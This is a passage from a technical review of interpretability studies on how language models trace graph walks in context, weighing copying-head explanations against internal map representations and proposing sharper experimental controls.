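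The results do not establish this explanation, although it reconciles the two earlier studies. If the directions mattered only because of the 32 heads, deleting the directions after removing the heads should not have reduced accuracy. Instead, accuracy fell by eight points, to the level of guessing. At least some of the effect must therefore pass through other components, perhaps weaker copying heads outside the top 32. The loss was smaller than the twenty points in the intact model, as one would expect if the heads and the directions overlap, but without the heads the model was only eight points above guessing to begin with.

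jackransome's summary of Arditi also needs correcting. According to jackransome, Arditi found that removing the induction heads destroys both accuracy and geometry. In fact the grid survived without the top induction heads and broke down only without the top previous-token heads.

The difference matters for the combined test because "copy heads" could refer to either kind. The accuracies suggest that jackransome means previous-token heads. jackransome cites a fall to 55% after removing two copy heads, and Arditi reported a fall to below 60% after removing the top two previous-token heads. With 32 heads removed, jackransome's 28% is close to Arditi's 30% for previous-token heads and well below the 40% for induction heads.

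If these were previous-token heads, removing them should already have broken up the grid. Deleting the three directions afterwards still lowered accuracy from 28% to 20%. If little of the grid was left by then, the directions must have carried something else the model needed, most likely the identity of the current word. Plotting the activations after removing the heads would show whether any of the grid was left.

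### Separating identity from place

An experimenter could check this by repeating the deletion on a task that needs word identity but no map, such as continuing a repeated list of the same sixteen words, shuffled once. If removing the three directions lowered accuracy as much as it did on the graph walk, damage to copying would be enough to explain jackransome's result. If accuracy hardly fell, the directions would have to do something more specific to the graph.

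The deletion could also have a better control. In a long list of words in random order, every word follows every other about equally often, so the class means differ by word but contain no map. The experimenter could find the main directions along which these means differ, keep only those at right angles to the grid plane, and delete enough of them from a graph walk to remove about as much of the variance between words as jackransome did. A drop to around 70% would suggest that any comparable loss of information about word identity does the same damage.

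A better version of Park and colleagues' test would change a word's place while keeping the word the same. Averaging each place's activations over many random arrangements would cancel out the words, but it would not isolate each place on a square grid, because the text doesn't indicate which corner is the top left. Rotating the grid along with its words produces exactly the same walks, so the average over all arrangements must be the same for all four corners, even if the model builds a perfect map each time.

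Exchanging just two words avoids this problem. In the grid at the start of this report, "bird" and "sand" both border "apple" and "milk", but "bird" also borders "car" and "sand" also borders "sun". After the exchange, "bird" borders "sun" instead of "car". A walk can end in "milk bird" in either version, so the experimenter can take the activation at the final "bird" from the second version and put it into the first. The current and preceding words are the same in both, and only the place of "bird" has changed.

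If the model then gave more probability to "sun", neither the current word nor the preceding one could explain the increase, and the model couldn't have copied the step from "bird" to "sun" from the first walk, which doesn't contain it. But the copying heads might already have retrieved "sun" during the second walk and written it into the activation. To rule this out, the experimenter would have to repeat the transfer at each layer and see whether the effect appears before those heads act. *Belief or Circuitry?* uses a related design, transferring activations between a grid walk and a ring walk that end on the same word.

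## Mixing two graphs and withholding edges

On a long walk over a single grid, copying what followed a word earlier and using a map of the grid lead to the same predictions, because each of the word's neighbours has followed it about equally often. To tell the two apart, an experimenter can make their predictions differ by leaving out some links, showing a link in one direction only, running two graphs over the same words, or giving two nodes the same word.

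### Links the walk never crosses

Suppose the experimenter generates a walk on the 4-by-4 grid that never steps between "apple" and "sand", the word directly below it. A model that only copies steps it has seen cannot predict the missing link, but one that has worked out the grid might. The walk doesn't show whether the link exists, because a complete grid with that link withheld and a grid that lacks it produce the same walks. A model therefore has reason to fill the gap only if it expects regular shapes.

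A longer walk makes this worse. Without the link, "sand" has two neighbours, and a walk of 1,400 words visits it about 60 times. If the link existed and the walk were random, a third of visits to "sand" would lead to "apple", so the chance of never seeing that step would be about 2 in 100 billion. After ten visits, or roughly 230 words, the chance would be almost 2%. A good reasoner who had spotted the grid would therefore predict "apple" at first and then stop. So a model that ignores a withheld link late in a long walk may still have a map of the grid. The best time to test is soon after the walk has covered the rest of the grid.

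The experimenter also needs a suitable word to compare with "apple". "Mango", at the other end of the row containing "sand", is suitable because both words are three steps from "sand" once the link is gone. A model that only blurs its record of which words follow which would give both some probability. A random walk from "sand" has a 1 in 24 chance of being at "apple" after three steps and a 1 in 32 chance of being at "mango", so blurring alone should put "apple" only slightly ahead. A large preference for "apple" would be much better evidence that the model's predictions are based on a grid.

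*Transferring structural knowledge across cognitive maps in humans and models* (Mark, Moran and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of this kind on people. Participants learned a graph of 36 pictures from separate pairs of neighbours, with many pairs withheld, and then judged which of two pictures was closer to a target. Both pictures were equally far from the target along the links participants had seen, so the correct answer depended on the withheld links. A simulated learner that used the successor representation did worse than chance. When the researchers smoothed that representation by keeping only its seven most informative patterns, the learner did better than chance, even though it had no knowledge of regular shapes.

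So a correct answer could have come from smoothing. To rule this out, the researchers varied what people had learned the day before. Two groups of 30 learned the same kind of hexagonal graph in the same way, but one group had practised the day before on two other hexagonal graphs with different pictures, and the other on graphs made of tight clusters. Those with hexagonal practice got 54% of the missing-link questions right and the others 50%, which was chance. Smoothing within the second day's graph cannot explain a difference that depends on the first day's practice. The effect was small, though, and came from a minority of participants who answered very reliably.

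In a more elaborate version of the task, Hosseini and colleagues gave each node of a 4-by-4 grid four related words, such as four animals or four foods. Each time the walk reached a node, the text showed one of its four words at random. They left out the steps between certain words on neighbouring nodes. Gemma-2-27B predicted these withheld steps, although it had never seen one word follow the other.

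This is more than exact copying of word pairs, but the researchers withheld only particular pairs, and the text still showed the link between the two nodes through their other words. If one animal has often preceded a food, a copying head that treats animals as interchangeable will predict that food after another animal. Gemma learned in training which words are animals, so it didn't have to infer anything about the grid's shape. Using four unrelated words for each node would make the test harder, because the model would have to learn the groups from the walk.

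Reversed links look like an easier test. A list of pairs could include "apple bird" many times but never "bird apple", while showing most other links in both directions. An induction circuit would then have no step from "bird" to "apple" to copy. However, previous-token heads store information about "apple" at every "bird" that follows it, and a later layer could use that information to predict "apple" after "bird". Success would rule out the standard induction rule as the explanation, but would show only that the model can use a remembered pair in both directions.

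### A grid and a ring in one context

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, a May 2026 preprint submitted to a workshop, Kowalyshyn and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B text that interleaved walks on a grid and a ring, and they varied the share of each. The two graphs shared words in one version and used separate words in another.

If both graphs use the same words, mixing them could in principle distinguish the two accounts. A model that pools all the pairs it has seen would predict neighbours from both graphs, while a model that tracks which graph the walk is on would predict only that graph's neighbours. But a model could also pass by copying, if an attention head matched the last two words instead of one. A 16-word grid and a 16-word ring placed at random share only about three links, so the last two words usually reveal which graph the walk is on.

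Kowalyshyn and colleagues instead based their argument on the activations. At intermediate mixtures, plots of the class means showed the grid in one pair of principal components and the ring in another. They argue that purely local copying would have difficulty producing two global shapes at once in "orthogonal principal subspaces".

The right angle between the two planes is no evidence, since principal components are always at right angles. The presence of both shapes is more interesting, but neighbour mixing could produce this too. Suppose that half of the words before each occurrence of "apple" are its neighbours on the grid and half are its neighbours on the ring, and that previous-token heads add their average to the vector for "apple". By the same arithmetic as for a single graph, this multiplies the smoothest patterns on both the grid and the ring by about 1.4, and an average pattern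 by about 0.9. Both shapes would then be among the largest components, even if the model hadn't worked out either graph. If the two graphs use separate words, mixing produces both shapes even more easily, because it forms a grid among one set of words and a ring among the other.

The normalised Dirichlet energy doesn't help their case either. Their account predicts that it should fall as the context grows, and it did not.

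### Treating context as evidence

The "belief" in the paper's title comes from a theory of how a model changes its mind as it reads. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, suppose that the model is choosing between two hypotheses, such as answering in its ordinary manner or as a particular character. It starts with some odds, and each example in the prompt shifts them. Researchers can also shift the odds from inside by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the model's activations. On this theory the effects add up:

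log odds = b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the model's initial leaning, N the number of examples, and m the strength of the steering. The constants a and γ convert steering and examples into evidence, and α, between 0 and 1, makes later examples count for less. The probability of the new behaviour is σ(log odds), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). As N grows, this probability changes slowly at first, then quickly around the point where the odds are even, then slowly again. Steering moves that point, so a model under positive steering needs fewer examples to switch.

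Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, giving it up to 128 examples of a character, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist, answering yes-or-no questions about itself. They made the steering vector by subtracting the model's average activations under one behaviour from its average activations under the other. For steering strengths not used to fit the formula, its predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities. It also predicted how many examples were needed for a switch, with a correlation of 0.97. The formula describes averages over many prompts. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and the pattern did not hold when steering was very strong. In some models, including phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

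Kowalyshyn and colleagues adapted the formula to graph tracing. Their two hypotheses are that the model has adopted the graph in the context or that it still relies on associations from training. Accuracy after N words is then

p(N) = p₀ + (q − p₀)·σ(b + γN^(1−α)),

where p₀ is the accuracy in the first 100 words and q the accuracy once the model has adopted the graph. To explain why Llama learned the ring sooner than the grid, they set b for each graph at b₀ − λK, where K is the length of the graph's description in bits and λ measures how strongly the model prefers simple graphs. They give the grid 96 bits and the ring 64.

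Two graphs are too few to test this appealing idea. The formula has two constants, b₀ and λ, which can be adjusted to match the two graphs' starting points. λ comes out positive whenever the ring starts ahead, whatever the reason. The full version also has separate values of γ, α and q for each graph. Testing whether description length matters would require several more graphs, including pairs where the simpler graph has more links.

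The bit counts are also a problem. They assume the graph is stored as a list of links, as a copier would store it, with four bits per link, enough to name one of sixteen words. A learner that already had the idea of a grid would need to specify only where the words go. Sixteen words can be placed on the grid in about 2.6 trillion different ways and on the ring in about 650 billion, so specifying an arrangement takes about 41 bits for the grid and 39 for the ring. For a learner with a concept of both shapes, the ring's advantage would shrink from 32 bits to 2.

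A good fit to the S-shaped curve doesn't count against copying either. The simple copier described earlier puts l/(l + cn) of its probability on valid words after l words of text, and that expression is exactly

σ(log l − log cn),

an S-curve in the logarithm of the context length. The belief formula approaches the same shape as α nears 1, because N^(1−α) is then close to 1 + (1 − α) log N. To match the copier, b would also have to be very negative. In the version with common words, the fitting procedure drove b₀ to −15, the lowest value it allowed. The researchers acknowledge this and warn that it may have pushed their estimate of λ towards zero. It is also what one might see if the accuracy followed the copier's curve.

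Bigelow and colleagues leave open how a network would carry out the updating. Counting successors can be a good way to update beliefs about which word comes next, so explanations based on belief and on circuitry may be compatible. The open question for graph tracing is whether the beliefs are about sixteen separate lists of successors or a single shape with the words placed on it.

### Moving information between the two graphs

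Kowalyshyn and colleagues' interventions address this more directly. In activation patching, researchers run a model on two prompts, copy an activation from one run (the donor) into the other (the recipient), and measure how far the recipient's answer moves towards the donor's. In each of the 200 pairs of prompts used here, one prompt was a grid walk and the other a ring walk. Both were 1,400 words long and ended on the same word. The researchers copied the residual stream at that last word, one layer at a time.

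They measured how strongly the model favoured the last word's neighbours on one graph over its neighbours on the other. A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means the recipient's preference came to match the donor's. They separately scored "held-out" neighbours, which were linked to the last word on the donor's graph but never appeared next to it, in either order, in the recipient's text. A positive score here means the model came to favour them.

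| Patched layer | Preference transferred | Held-out neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.60 | −2.81 |
| 26 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| 30 | 0.99 | 2.00 |

The held-out score doesn't rule out copying. A copier should fail on unseen links, but only the recipient's walk lacked the held-out links. The donor's walk would have crossed each of them dozens of times, so the patch could have carried over a prediction that copying heads had already made there.

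The pattern across layers fits this explanation. Layer 30 is the second-to-last layer in Llama-3.1-8B, so almost nothing remains that could change the answer, and a transfer of 0.99 is close to inevitable. At layer 16, midway through the network, the patch transferred more than half of the overall preference, but the held-out neighbours still scored well below zero. This doesn't rule out a map, because later layers could still read the earlier words of the recipient's walk, which would pull the answer back towards the recipient's graph. The walks also differed in their second-to-last word, which is always a valid answer, so even a trace of that word in the patch would help it succeed. Using walks that end on the same two words would remove that advantage.

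To steer the model, the researchers averaged its activations separately over 1,000 grid walks and 1,000 ring walks, then subtracted one average from the other. They added the resulting vector at layers 20 to 28 on 500 new pairs of prompts. In the direction that worked better, the vector moved the model's preference 0.087 of the way to the other graph at a multiplier of 1, and 0.449 of the way at a multiplier of 5. Random vectors of the same length moved it only 0.019 of the way at a multiplier of 5. The result was −0.006 for a vector made after shuffling the grid and ring labels.

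The shuffled labels are a better control than the random vectors because they use the same set of activations. The result is good evidence that Llama's activations differ consistently between grid and ring walks and that the difference affects its predictions. It is less clear that the difference concerns the shape of the graph. A ring walk contains no information about which words are neighbours on some grid. If the words changed places from walk to walk, the average vector couldn't contain that information either, so it could shift the preference only by weakening the ring's predictions. If the words stayed in place, the vector could raise the probability of words in the middle of the grid, which appear more often in grid walks than in ring walks. In either case, one vector added in the same way after every word couldn't contain a separate list of neighbours for each word. Consistent with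 this, the researchers had trouble using it to shift the predictions for particular held-out links.

A model could also tell grid walks from ring walks without a map. On the ring, half of all steps return immediately to the previous word, compared with a third on the grid, and there are fewer valid continuations. A direction that encodes how repetitive or predictable the text is would separate the two and might well affect the model's confidence.

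A fairer test would compare a grid with a scrambled version of it. Scrambling means repeatedly replacing two links, A–B and C–D, with A–D and C–B until the grid's layout is gone, while keeping the graph connected. Every word keeps its number of neighbours, so long walks on the two graphs have the same word frequencies, average number of continuations, and rate of immediate returns. If a steering vector still separated the grid from the scrambled graph and shifted predictions in the expected way, repetition and frequency could not explain the result.

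Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying by induction circuits and genuine inference about structure operate in parallel. On their reading, patching transfers almost everything because it replaces the whole activation, including details about individual links, whereas the steering vector contains only what grid walks have in common. This is a sensible explanation of the gap, and a model could easily represent both the general kind of text in its context and specific pairs from it. Arditi's ablations are compatible with this, since accuracy kept rising with context after the strongest induction heads were removed. But the general signal could come from simple statistics of the walk. To justify calling it inference about structure, an experiment would have to isolate a prediction that copying cannot make, and none of these experiments does.

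### A mechanism with hidden places

The argument is hard to settle partly because the alternative to copying is often vague, but research on navigation offers a worked example. George, Rikhye and colleagues (2021), in *Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps*, built a model that can give one observation several hidden states, called clones. Suppose the data contains the sequences A, C, E and B, C, D. A table of adjacent pairs records that both E and D follow C, so it will also predict A, C, D. The clone model can use one clone of C after A and another after B, each with its own successor.

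The probability of a sequence x₁, …, x_N is the sum, over every way of choosing a clone z_n for each observation, of

P(z₁) · P(z₂ | z₁) · … · P(z_N | z_{N−1}).

Training adjusts the transition probabilities, splitting an observation into several clones where that improves prediction and merging contexts where it doesn't. George and colleagues tried it on a simulated room with 48 places but only four colours, so a single colour gave little information about location. After 50,000 random steps, the model's transitions formed an accurate plan of the room. The model also received the direction of each step, which a language model tracing a graph does not. Without directions, it recovered only part of the layout. In another test, five rooms contained the same 25 observations in different arrangements, and the simulated walker moved between rooms without warning. The model learned separate clones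 for each room and used recent observations to identify the current one. Llama has the same task when given a mixture of a grid and a ring.

This model has no advantage on the standard graph-tracing task, because every word belongs to one node. One clone per word is therefore enough, and the transition table becomes a table of word pairs.

The clones become useful when the model can reuse a layout. George and colleagues kept the transitions learned in one room and moved the model to a second room with the same layout but different observations. The model had to relearn only which observation belongs to which clone. After a short walk around the edge of the second room, it found shortcuts through places it had never visited. It could do this because it already assumed the room's layout, and a learner must likewise assume a graph's shape to fill in a withheld link.

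In *Schema-learning and rebinding as mechanisms of in-context learning and emergence* (NeurIPS 2023), Swaminathan, Dedieu and colleagues call this step rebinding and propose it as an explanation of in-context learning. They trained a clone model on thirteen operations on lists and matrices, such as reversing a list. With enough clones, the model could infer the operation from a single example made of unfamiliar symbols and apply it to another list. Without rebinding it failed, even though it could still compare the prompt with every operation it knew. They argue that choosing among known hypotheses is only part of in-context learning, since the model must also attach new symbols to the old structure. The belief account of graph tracing has the same gap. A model may have seen many grids in training, but not this arrangement of "apple", "bird" and "milk", so it has to bind the words to places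 as well as decide that the shape is a grid.

How a transformer would do this is unknown. Swaminathan and colleagues conjecture that its layers contain many templates, some based on position and others on content, which compete to match the prompt. They did not look for such templates inside a transformer.

Some evidence suggests that language models can track hidden states from context alone. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on sequences of 20,000 letters from hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between hidden states and emit a letter at each step. The sequences used only two or three letters, and in most of the processes the last letter did not reveal the state. The best prediction of the next letter therefore depends on the belief state, which is the probability of each hidden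 state given all the letters so far. A linear readout recovered the belief states from the models' activations with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. Setting that part of the activations to an unrelated belief state made the models' predictions much worse, while inserting an appropriate one left them about as good as before.

Copying single pairs is not enough here. On the four main examples, Qwen3.5-9B predicted as well as a formula that uses the last 4 to 11 letters. But Balcells and colleagues point out that a model could reach this accuracy with a rule based on recent letters, without computing any belief state. With three letters there are only 81 possible runs of four, so each run appears about 250 times on average in 20,000 letters. A circuit that matched the last four letters would therefore have many examples to copy. A belief state is calculated from the letters so far,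 mostly the recent ones, so a linear readout could also recover much of it from traces of those letters.

Graph tracing could use the same idea, with a gap that a model cannot fill by matching and copying longer runs of words. Suppose "apple" replaces "rock" in the bottom right corner of the grid and also stays in the top left. After "bird apple", the walk is in the top left and can continue to "bird" or "sand". From "apple" in the bottom right, it can continue to "box" or "phone". The walk shown to the model would never contain "bird apple sand", but would contain "sand apple bird" and "sand apple sand".

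A model that copies from single pairs would spread the probability after "bird apple" over all four words, and one that copies by matching two words would predict only "bird". A model with a separate clone of "apple" for each corner would predict both "bird" and "sand", since each of them leads into and out of the same clone. As with a withheld link, the test has to come early, because in a long walk the absence of "bird apple sand" starts to suggest that the sequence isn't allowed. A model that copies more loosely could also predict "sand" if it treated "bird" and "sand" as similar. But the words are unrelated in ordinary English, so it would have to learn from the walk that they lead to the same corner, which is much of what the clones represent.

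## Asking the model to use the graph later or for a new rule

Besides continuing the walk, someone who had worked out the grid could answer a question about it a minute later or name the word two places below "house". Lepori and colleagues tested whether language models can do either. Their study came out in February 2026 and appeared in July in the proceedings of ACL, a computational linguistics conference. They used four open models trained to follow instructions: Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. The graphs were lines and square grids of 16 and 25 words.

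The researchers ran their tests at the context length where each model's activations best matched the graph, measured by distance correlation in the last and third-to-last layers. These lengths vary a lot. With the walk in the model's own reply, Gemma-3-27b read 350 words for the 4-by-4 grid and 650 for the 5-by-5 grid, but Gemma-3-4b read only 100 words for the 5-by-5 grid. A 100-word walk will often miss at least one corner of that grid, so a poor score there could simply mean the model had too little information.

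### Answering after a delay

A chat model reads a conversation as one text, with special formatting tokens marking where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. In the first experiment, the researchers put the walk in one of two places. In the prefilled condition, the walk was in the model's reply, as if the model had written it, and the model only had to add the next word. In the instruction condition, the walk was in the user's message and the model had to give the next word in its reply, so several formatting tokens separated the last word of the walk from the answer.

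The design follows Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank, who found in 2024 that language models predict the next word of ordinary sentences less well when they have to delay the prediction. Hu and Frank saw this as a case of extra task demands hiding what smaller models can do.

Over 1,000 arrangements of the words, the open models reliably gave a valid neighbour when the walk was in their own reply but struggled when it was in the user's message. The geometry does not explain this gap, because the activations matched the graph about equally well in both conditions, and any small difference favoured the condition with the walk in the user's message.

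The two conditions initially used different context lengths. For the 16-word line, for example, OLMo's context contained 150 pairs in the prefilled condition and 1,400 in the instruction condition. But the models still performed poorly in the instruction condition when the researchers gave them a long context of fixed length, so neither the mismatch nor a shortage of context explains the gap. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations are largely inert.

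Simple copying also predicts the gap, though this is an inference from how induction circuits work, which Lepori and colleagues did not test. When the walk is in the model's reply, the last token is a word such as "sand", and an induction head can look up what followed "sand" earlier. When the walk is in the user's message, the last token is a formatting token, and an induction head there would look up what followed earlier copies of that token, which is unrelated to the grid. To answer correctly, the model has to copy "sand" to the last position and then look up what followed it, or copy over the prediction it already made at "sand".

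A model with a map would also need an extra step to retrieve its current place from the last word of the walk. The drop in accuracy therefore doesn't favour copying over a map, and it doesn't show that the representation played no part in predicting the next word.

An experimenter could learn more by reading off the model's next-word prediction at the last word of the walk, while it is still inside the user's message. A transformer processes text from left to right, so the formatting tokens that follow cannot change any activation at that word. If the prediction there was usually valid, the model had used its information about the graph but failed to carry the result a few tokens further. The experimenter could also ask the model to repeat the last word of the walk. A model that could not do this would have a problem with the format, regardless of what it had learned about the grid.

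### Applying a new rule to the same grid

The second experiment is adaptive world modelling. The model reads a walk, then some pairs of words that follow a hidden rule, and has to complete a new pair. In the 4-by-4 grid used earlier, the third column reads "car", "house", "opera", "phone" from top to bottom. With the rule "two steps down", the second part of the prompt might contain these pairs:

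```
bird  -> plane
car   -> opera
egg   -> box
sand  -> math
milk  -> code
mango -> rock
house -> ?
```

The answer is "phone". The walk never goes directly from "house" to "phone", so the model can't copy the step. It has to connect "house" to "opera" and "opera" to "phone". It also has to work out the direction, because six words are two links away from "house": "phone", "sand", "bird", "egg", "plane" and "box". The walk doesn't indicate which way is down, so the researchers used example pairs to show the direction instead of an instruction in words.

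They also tried a one-step rule on every graph, and a rule that moves two places down and one across on the 5-by-5 grid. Most prompts contained ten examples. Prompts for the two-step rule on the 4-by-4 grid contained only six, because only eight words on that grid have another word two places below them. The walk and the examples were in the model's reply. Each condition used 1,000 arrangements of the words.

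All four open models did badly. Their best results were on the 4-by-4 grid, where they reached about 40% on both the one-step and two-step rules.

### What a model could score without a map

For a one-step rule, the correct answer is always a neighbour of the query word, so a model could guess from the neighbours it has seen. On the 4-by-4 grid, twelve words have another word below them. A random neighbour is right half the time for the two top corners, a third of the time for the six other words with three neighbours, and a quarter of the time for the four words in the middle. The average is one third. The table gives this baseline, which Lepori and colleagues report for each graph. For the two-step rule, it gives a similar calculation that assumes the model picks at random from the words two links away.

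| Graph | One-step rule, random neighbour | Two-step rule, random word two links away |
|---|---|---|
| 16-word line | 53% | 57% |
| 25-word line | 52% | 54% |
| 4-by-4 grid | 33% | 25% |
| 5-by-5 grid | 31% | 21% |

So 40% on the one-step rule is only slightly better than guessing a neighbour. On the two-step rule, 40% is well above the 6% or so expected from guessing evenly among sixteen words, but a model that had learned only the list of words from the walk could score 33%. The six pairs and the query above use thirteen of the sixteen words, so the model could rule those out and guess among "apple", "sun" and "phone".

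A model could do far better by combining elimination with the links. It could find the words two links away from the query, cross out any that the examples have used, and pick at random from the rest. This would average about 80% on the 4-by-4 grid without the model working out which way is down. In the example above, "apple" and "sun" are both three links from "house", so "phone" is the only candidate left. For the one-step rule, choosing a neighbour that has not yet been an answer would score about 59%.

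These figures make the 4-by-4 grid a weaker test of whether a model has a map, because a model could get a high score without one. The low scores also can't be attributed specifically to a failure to use a map. The models predict valid next words in the prefilled condition, so they have some access to the links while tracing the walk. A list of those links and some elimination would have been enough for 59% on the one-step rule, but the models got about 40%, so they failed to make good use even of the individual links.

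Copying may even have hurt them. If the same label or separator comes before every answer, a copying head at that token will retrieve the earlier answers. Each of those answers is correct only for its own query, so all the retrieved words are wrong for the current one.

### Looking for the cause of the failure

A model could fail because it can't work out the rule, even with full knowledge of the grid. To test this, Lepori and colleagues stated every word's position, in lines such as "Coordinates: 0 0 Item: city", and then gave the same kind of examples. Accuracy was usually much higher, and some models exceeded 75% on the one-step and two-step rules on the 4-by-4 grid. Difficulty with the rule therefore doesn't fully explain the failures, although scores varied considerably between models.

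If the coordinates are stated, the model no longer has to infer the layout. It also no longer has to combine links, since it can add two to a row number and look for the word with the new coordinates. An intermediate version would list every link once, in sentences such as "house is next to opera", and leave the model to combine them. If accuracy stayed low, the difficulty would be in combining the links. If it rose to the level reached with coordinates, the difficulty would be in extracting the links from the walk.

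Lepori and colleagues also compared the geometry of the words in the walk with that of the same words in the examples. They ran 50 new prompts for each model and graph, and divided the normalised Dirichlet energy in the examples by the energy over the last 50 words of the walk (or the last 50 pairs, for a line). The ratio was above 1, so the words matched the graph less well in the examples than in the walk. The paper describes the inverse ratio, but its interpretation only makes sense with the ratio given here. They see this as a sign that the models were not using the representation to learn the rule.

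Neighbour mixing would produce the same result. In the examples for the two-step rule, a word comes after a separator or after a word that is usually not its neighbour, so previous-token heads would not usually mix it with a neighbour. Noise could also explain part of the difference. On the 4-by-4 grid, each word occurs about three times in the last 50 words of the walk but only once in the six pairs, so the averages for the pairs are noisier, which pushes the normalised energy towards its chance level.

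A model could use the map without rebuilding it in the examples. Attention heads at "house" in the query could retrieve its map position from "house" in the walk. Weak geometry in the examples shows that the models did not carry the map forward intact, but it does not rule out this kind of retrieval.

Longer contexts did not help with the new rules either, though the researchers tested this only on Gemma-3-27b. Moving the walk, instructions and examples into the user's message left that model's accuracy about as poor as before.

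### Reasoning in words

Lepori and colleagues then tested four closed models from 2025: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and GPT-5. These models write a chain of reasoning before they answer, so they could write down each word's neighbours, arrange them and count two places along, regardless of what their activations encoded. The researchers gave them walks of 1,500 words on the grids and 1,500 pairs on the lines. They limited the Gemini models to 5,000 tokens of reasoning and set no such limit for GPT-5.

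The closed models did better than the open ones, mainly on lines. Some were fairly accurate there with the one-step and two-step rules, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Missing information can't explain this, since a 1,500-word walk crosses each of the 24 links in the 4-by-4 grid about 60 times.

Lines are easier than grids in several ways. Someone working on paper can join the pairs of a line end to end into a single list, but has to fit a grid together in two dimensions. Picking at random from the words two links away also scores higher on a line, with 57% on the 16-word line and 25% on the 4-by-4 grid. A model that could follow two links but ignored direction would therefore seem to understand lines much better than grids.

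Matsutani and colleagues left lines out of their tests for a related reason. On a walk along a line, the word two positions earlier in the text is either the current word or a word two steps away, so a model could find candidate answers by copying. This shortcut is much less of a problem in the earlier study by Lepori and colleagues, who used random pairs for their lines, so the word two positions earlier usually belongs to an unrelated pair.

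On next-word prediction, the pattern across graphs was the reverse. All the closed models except Gemini 2.5 Flash did well, especially on grids, which surprised the researchers. Copying could explain the better results on grids. In a walk, any word that followed the current word earlier is a valid next word, but in a list of pairs such words are much less reliable, so a model that copied them would make more mistakes on the lines, even though a line is the simpler graph.

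#### Knowing the layout

When the researchers stated the coordinates, both Gemini models solved the rule tasks almost perfectly. The models could evidently infer the rule from examples and apply it, so their errors without stated coordinates came from not having a usable layout.

To test whether the models had found the layout, the researchers showed them 1,000 grid walks and asked them to describe the structure behind each one. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the descriptions, accepting any that mentioned a grid of the right size. Both models did well but not perfectly. As the researchers acknowledge, this test is lenient, since a description could pass with every word in the wrong place. A model could also count sixteen different words, find that each has two to four neighbours, and answer "a 4-by-4 grid" without working out where any of the words belong.

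In another test, the researchers gave the closed models the size of the grid and explained that the examples map one position to another. Accuracy improved but was still not perfect, so recognising the kind of problem was only part of the original difficulty.

#### Taking the reasoning away

If written reasoning supplied the map, removing that reasoning should make the models perform worse. The researchers could switch it off in Gemini 2.5 Flash but could only cut it to 128 tokens in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Pro often got worse at both next-word prediction and the new rules. Flash's results were mixed, and in many cases it improved greatly, most of all at predicting the next word on lines.

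Lepori and colleagues speculate that, without written reasoning, Flash had to rely on its internal representations, which may have been better than its notes. A simpler explanation is also possible. Next-word prediction needs only one remembered link, which a model can retrieve directly, while a long written analysis of 1,500 pairs gives it many chances to make a mistake. Neither explanation accounts for Pro's results. The researchers had no access to either model's activations, so they could not compare the notes with the internal geometry.

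#### Newer models

These four models are all at least a year old, so the collapse on grids may not apply to current ones. In September 2026, Matsutani and colleagues reported results for three newer closed models: GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus. They used a two-step rule on five kinds of grid, including the 4-by-4 and 5-by-5 square grids. But to keep the models from reasoning at length, they set the reasoning effort to "none" or "low", asked for a single word from a list of allowed answers, and capped the response at 16 tokens.

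These results therefore apply to what newer models can do almost immediately. No one seems to have published a test in which a 2026 model can reason freely about the walk before applying a new rule, so it is unknown whether current reasoning models still fail on grids.

### Are the representations inert?

Lepori and colleagues define an inert representation by what it causes, but they did not change any activations in these experiments. They inferred that the representations were inert because the geometry was present and the answers were poor. However, a representation could affect a model's answers without making them correct, for example by raising the probability of all the words near "house". It would then be deployable on their definition, even though it would not help the model answer correctly.

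Matsutani and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They ran the two-step rule on three Qwen3 models with much shorter walks. They then removed the directions from which a probe could read the graph and, as a control, removed equally large amounts in random directions. Without solved demonstrations, the setting closest to the earlier study, removing the graph directions did less damage than removing random ones in 14 of 15 combinations of model and graph. For Qwen3-4B on the 4-by-4 grid, the log probability of the correct answer fell by 0.12 after the graph removal and by 0.22 after the random one.

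This is the expected result if the models made no special use of the map. But the removal was far from complete. After twenty rounds of removal in Qwen3-4B, a new probe could still recover the graph from layer 20 with an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.78 before removal and 0.50 for guessing. The model might have relied on what was left.

In their conclusion, Lepori and colleagues write that the representations are often unusable even for next-word prediction. That is true in the instruction condition, but the models predicted well in the prefilled condition. Other studies have shown that graph-related activations matter during the walk. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, adding a vector that separates grid walks from ring walks shifted the next-word predictions. Hosseini and colleagues found that Gemma-2-27B could predict steps between particular words even when those steps were missing from its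 context. Neither result proves that the model uses a map, but both count against a blanket claim that the information has no effect.

#### A map that forms too late

The map may be in a layer whose output later words can't use. At each layer, attention reads the previous layers' output at earlier words. The last layer's output at "house" can help predict the next word, but attention at later words can't read it because no layer follows. The output of the third-to-last layer is available only to the final two layers.

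Lepori and colleagues used these same two layers to choose their context lengths. A good match there doesn't guarantee that the map was also present in the middle layers, where the model could use it to answer a later question. To apply the two-step rule, a model has to relate the example pairs to the grid, find the query word's place and then find the word two places below it, and two layers leave very little room to compute all this.

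Lepori and colleagues seem to have something like this in mind when they suggest making the information available to earlier layers. An experimenter could take the late-layer activation of "house" from the walk, insert it into an early layer at "house" in the query, and let the model continue from there. If the model then answered "phone" more often, the map would be usable but would normally form too late. The experiment would also need a control that inserts the activation of a different word, and a check that the gain did not come from a stored prediction of "opera". Such a map would still be inert in their sense, but moving it to an earlier layer would fix the problem, whereas a map that no component could read would require new training.

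#### Not connecting the examples with the walk

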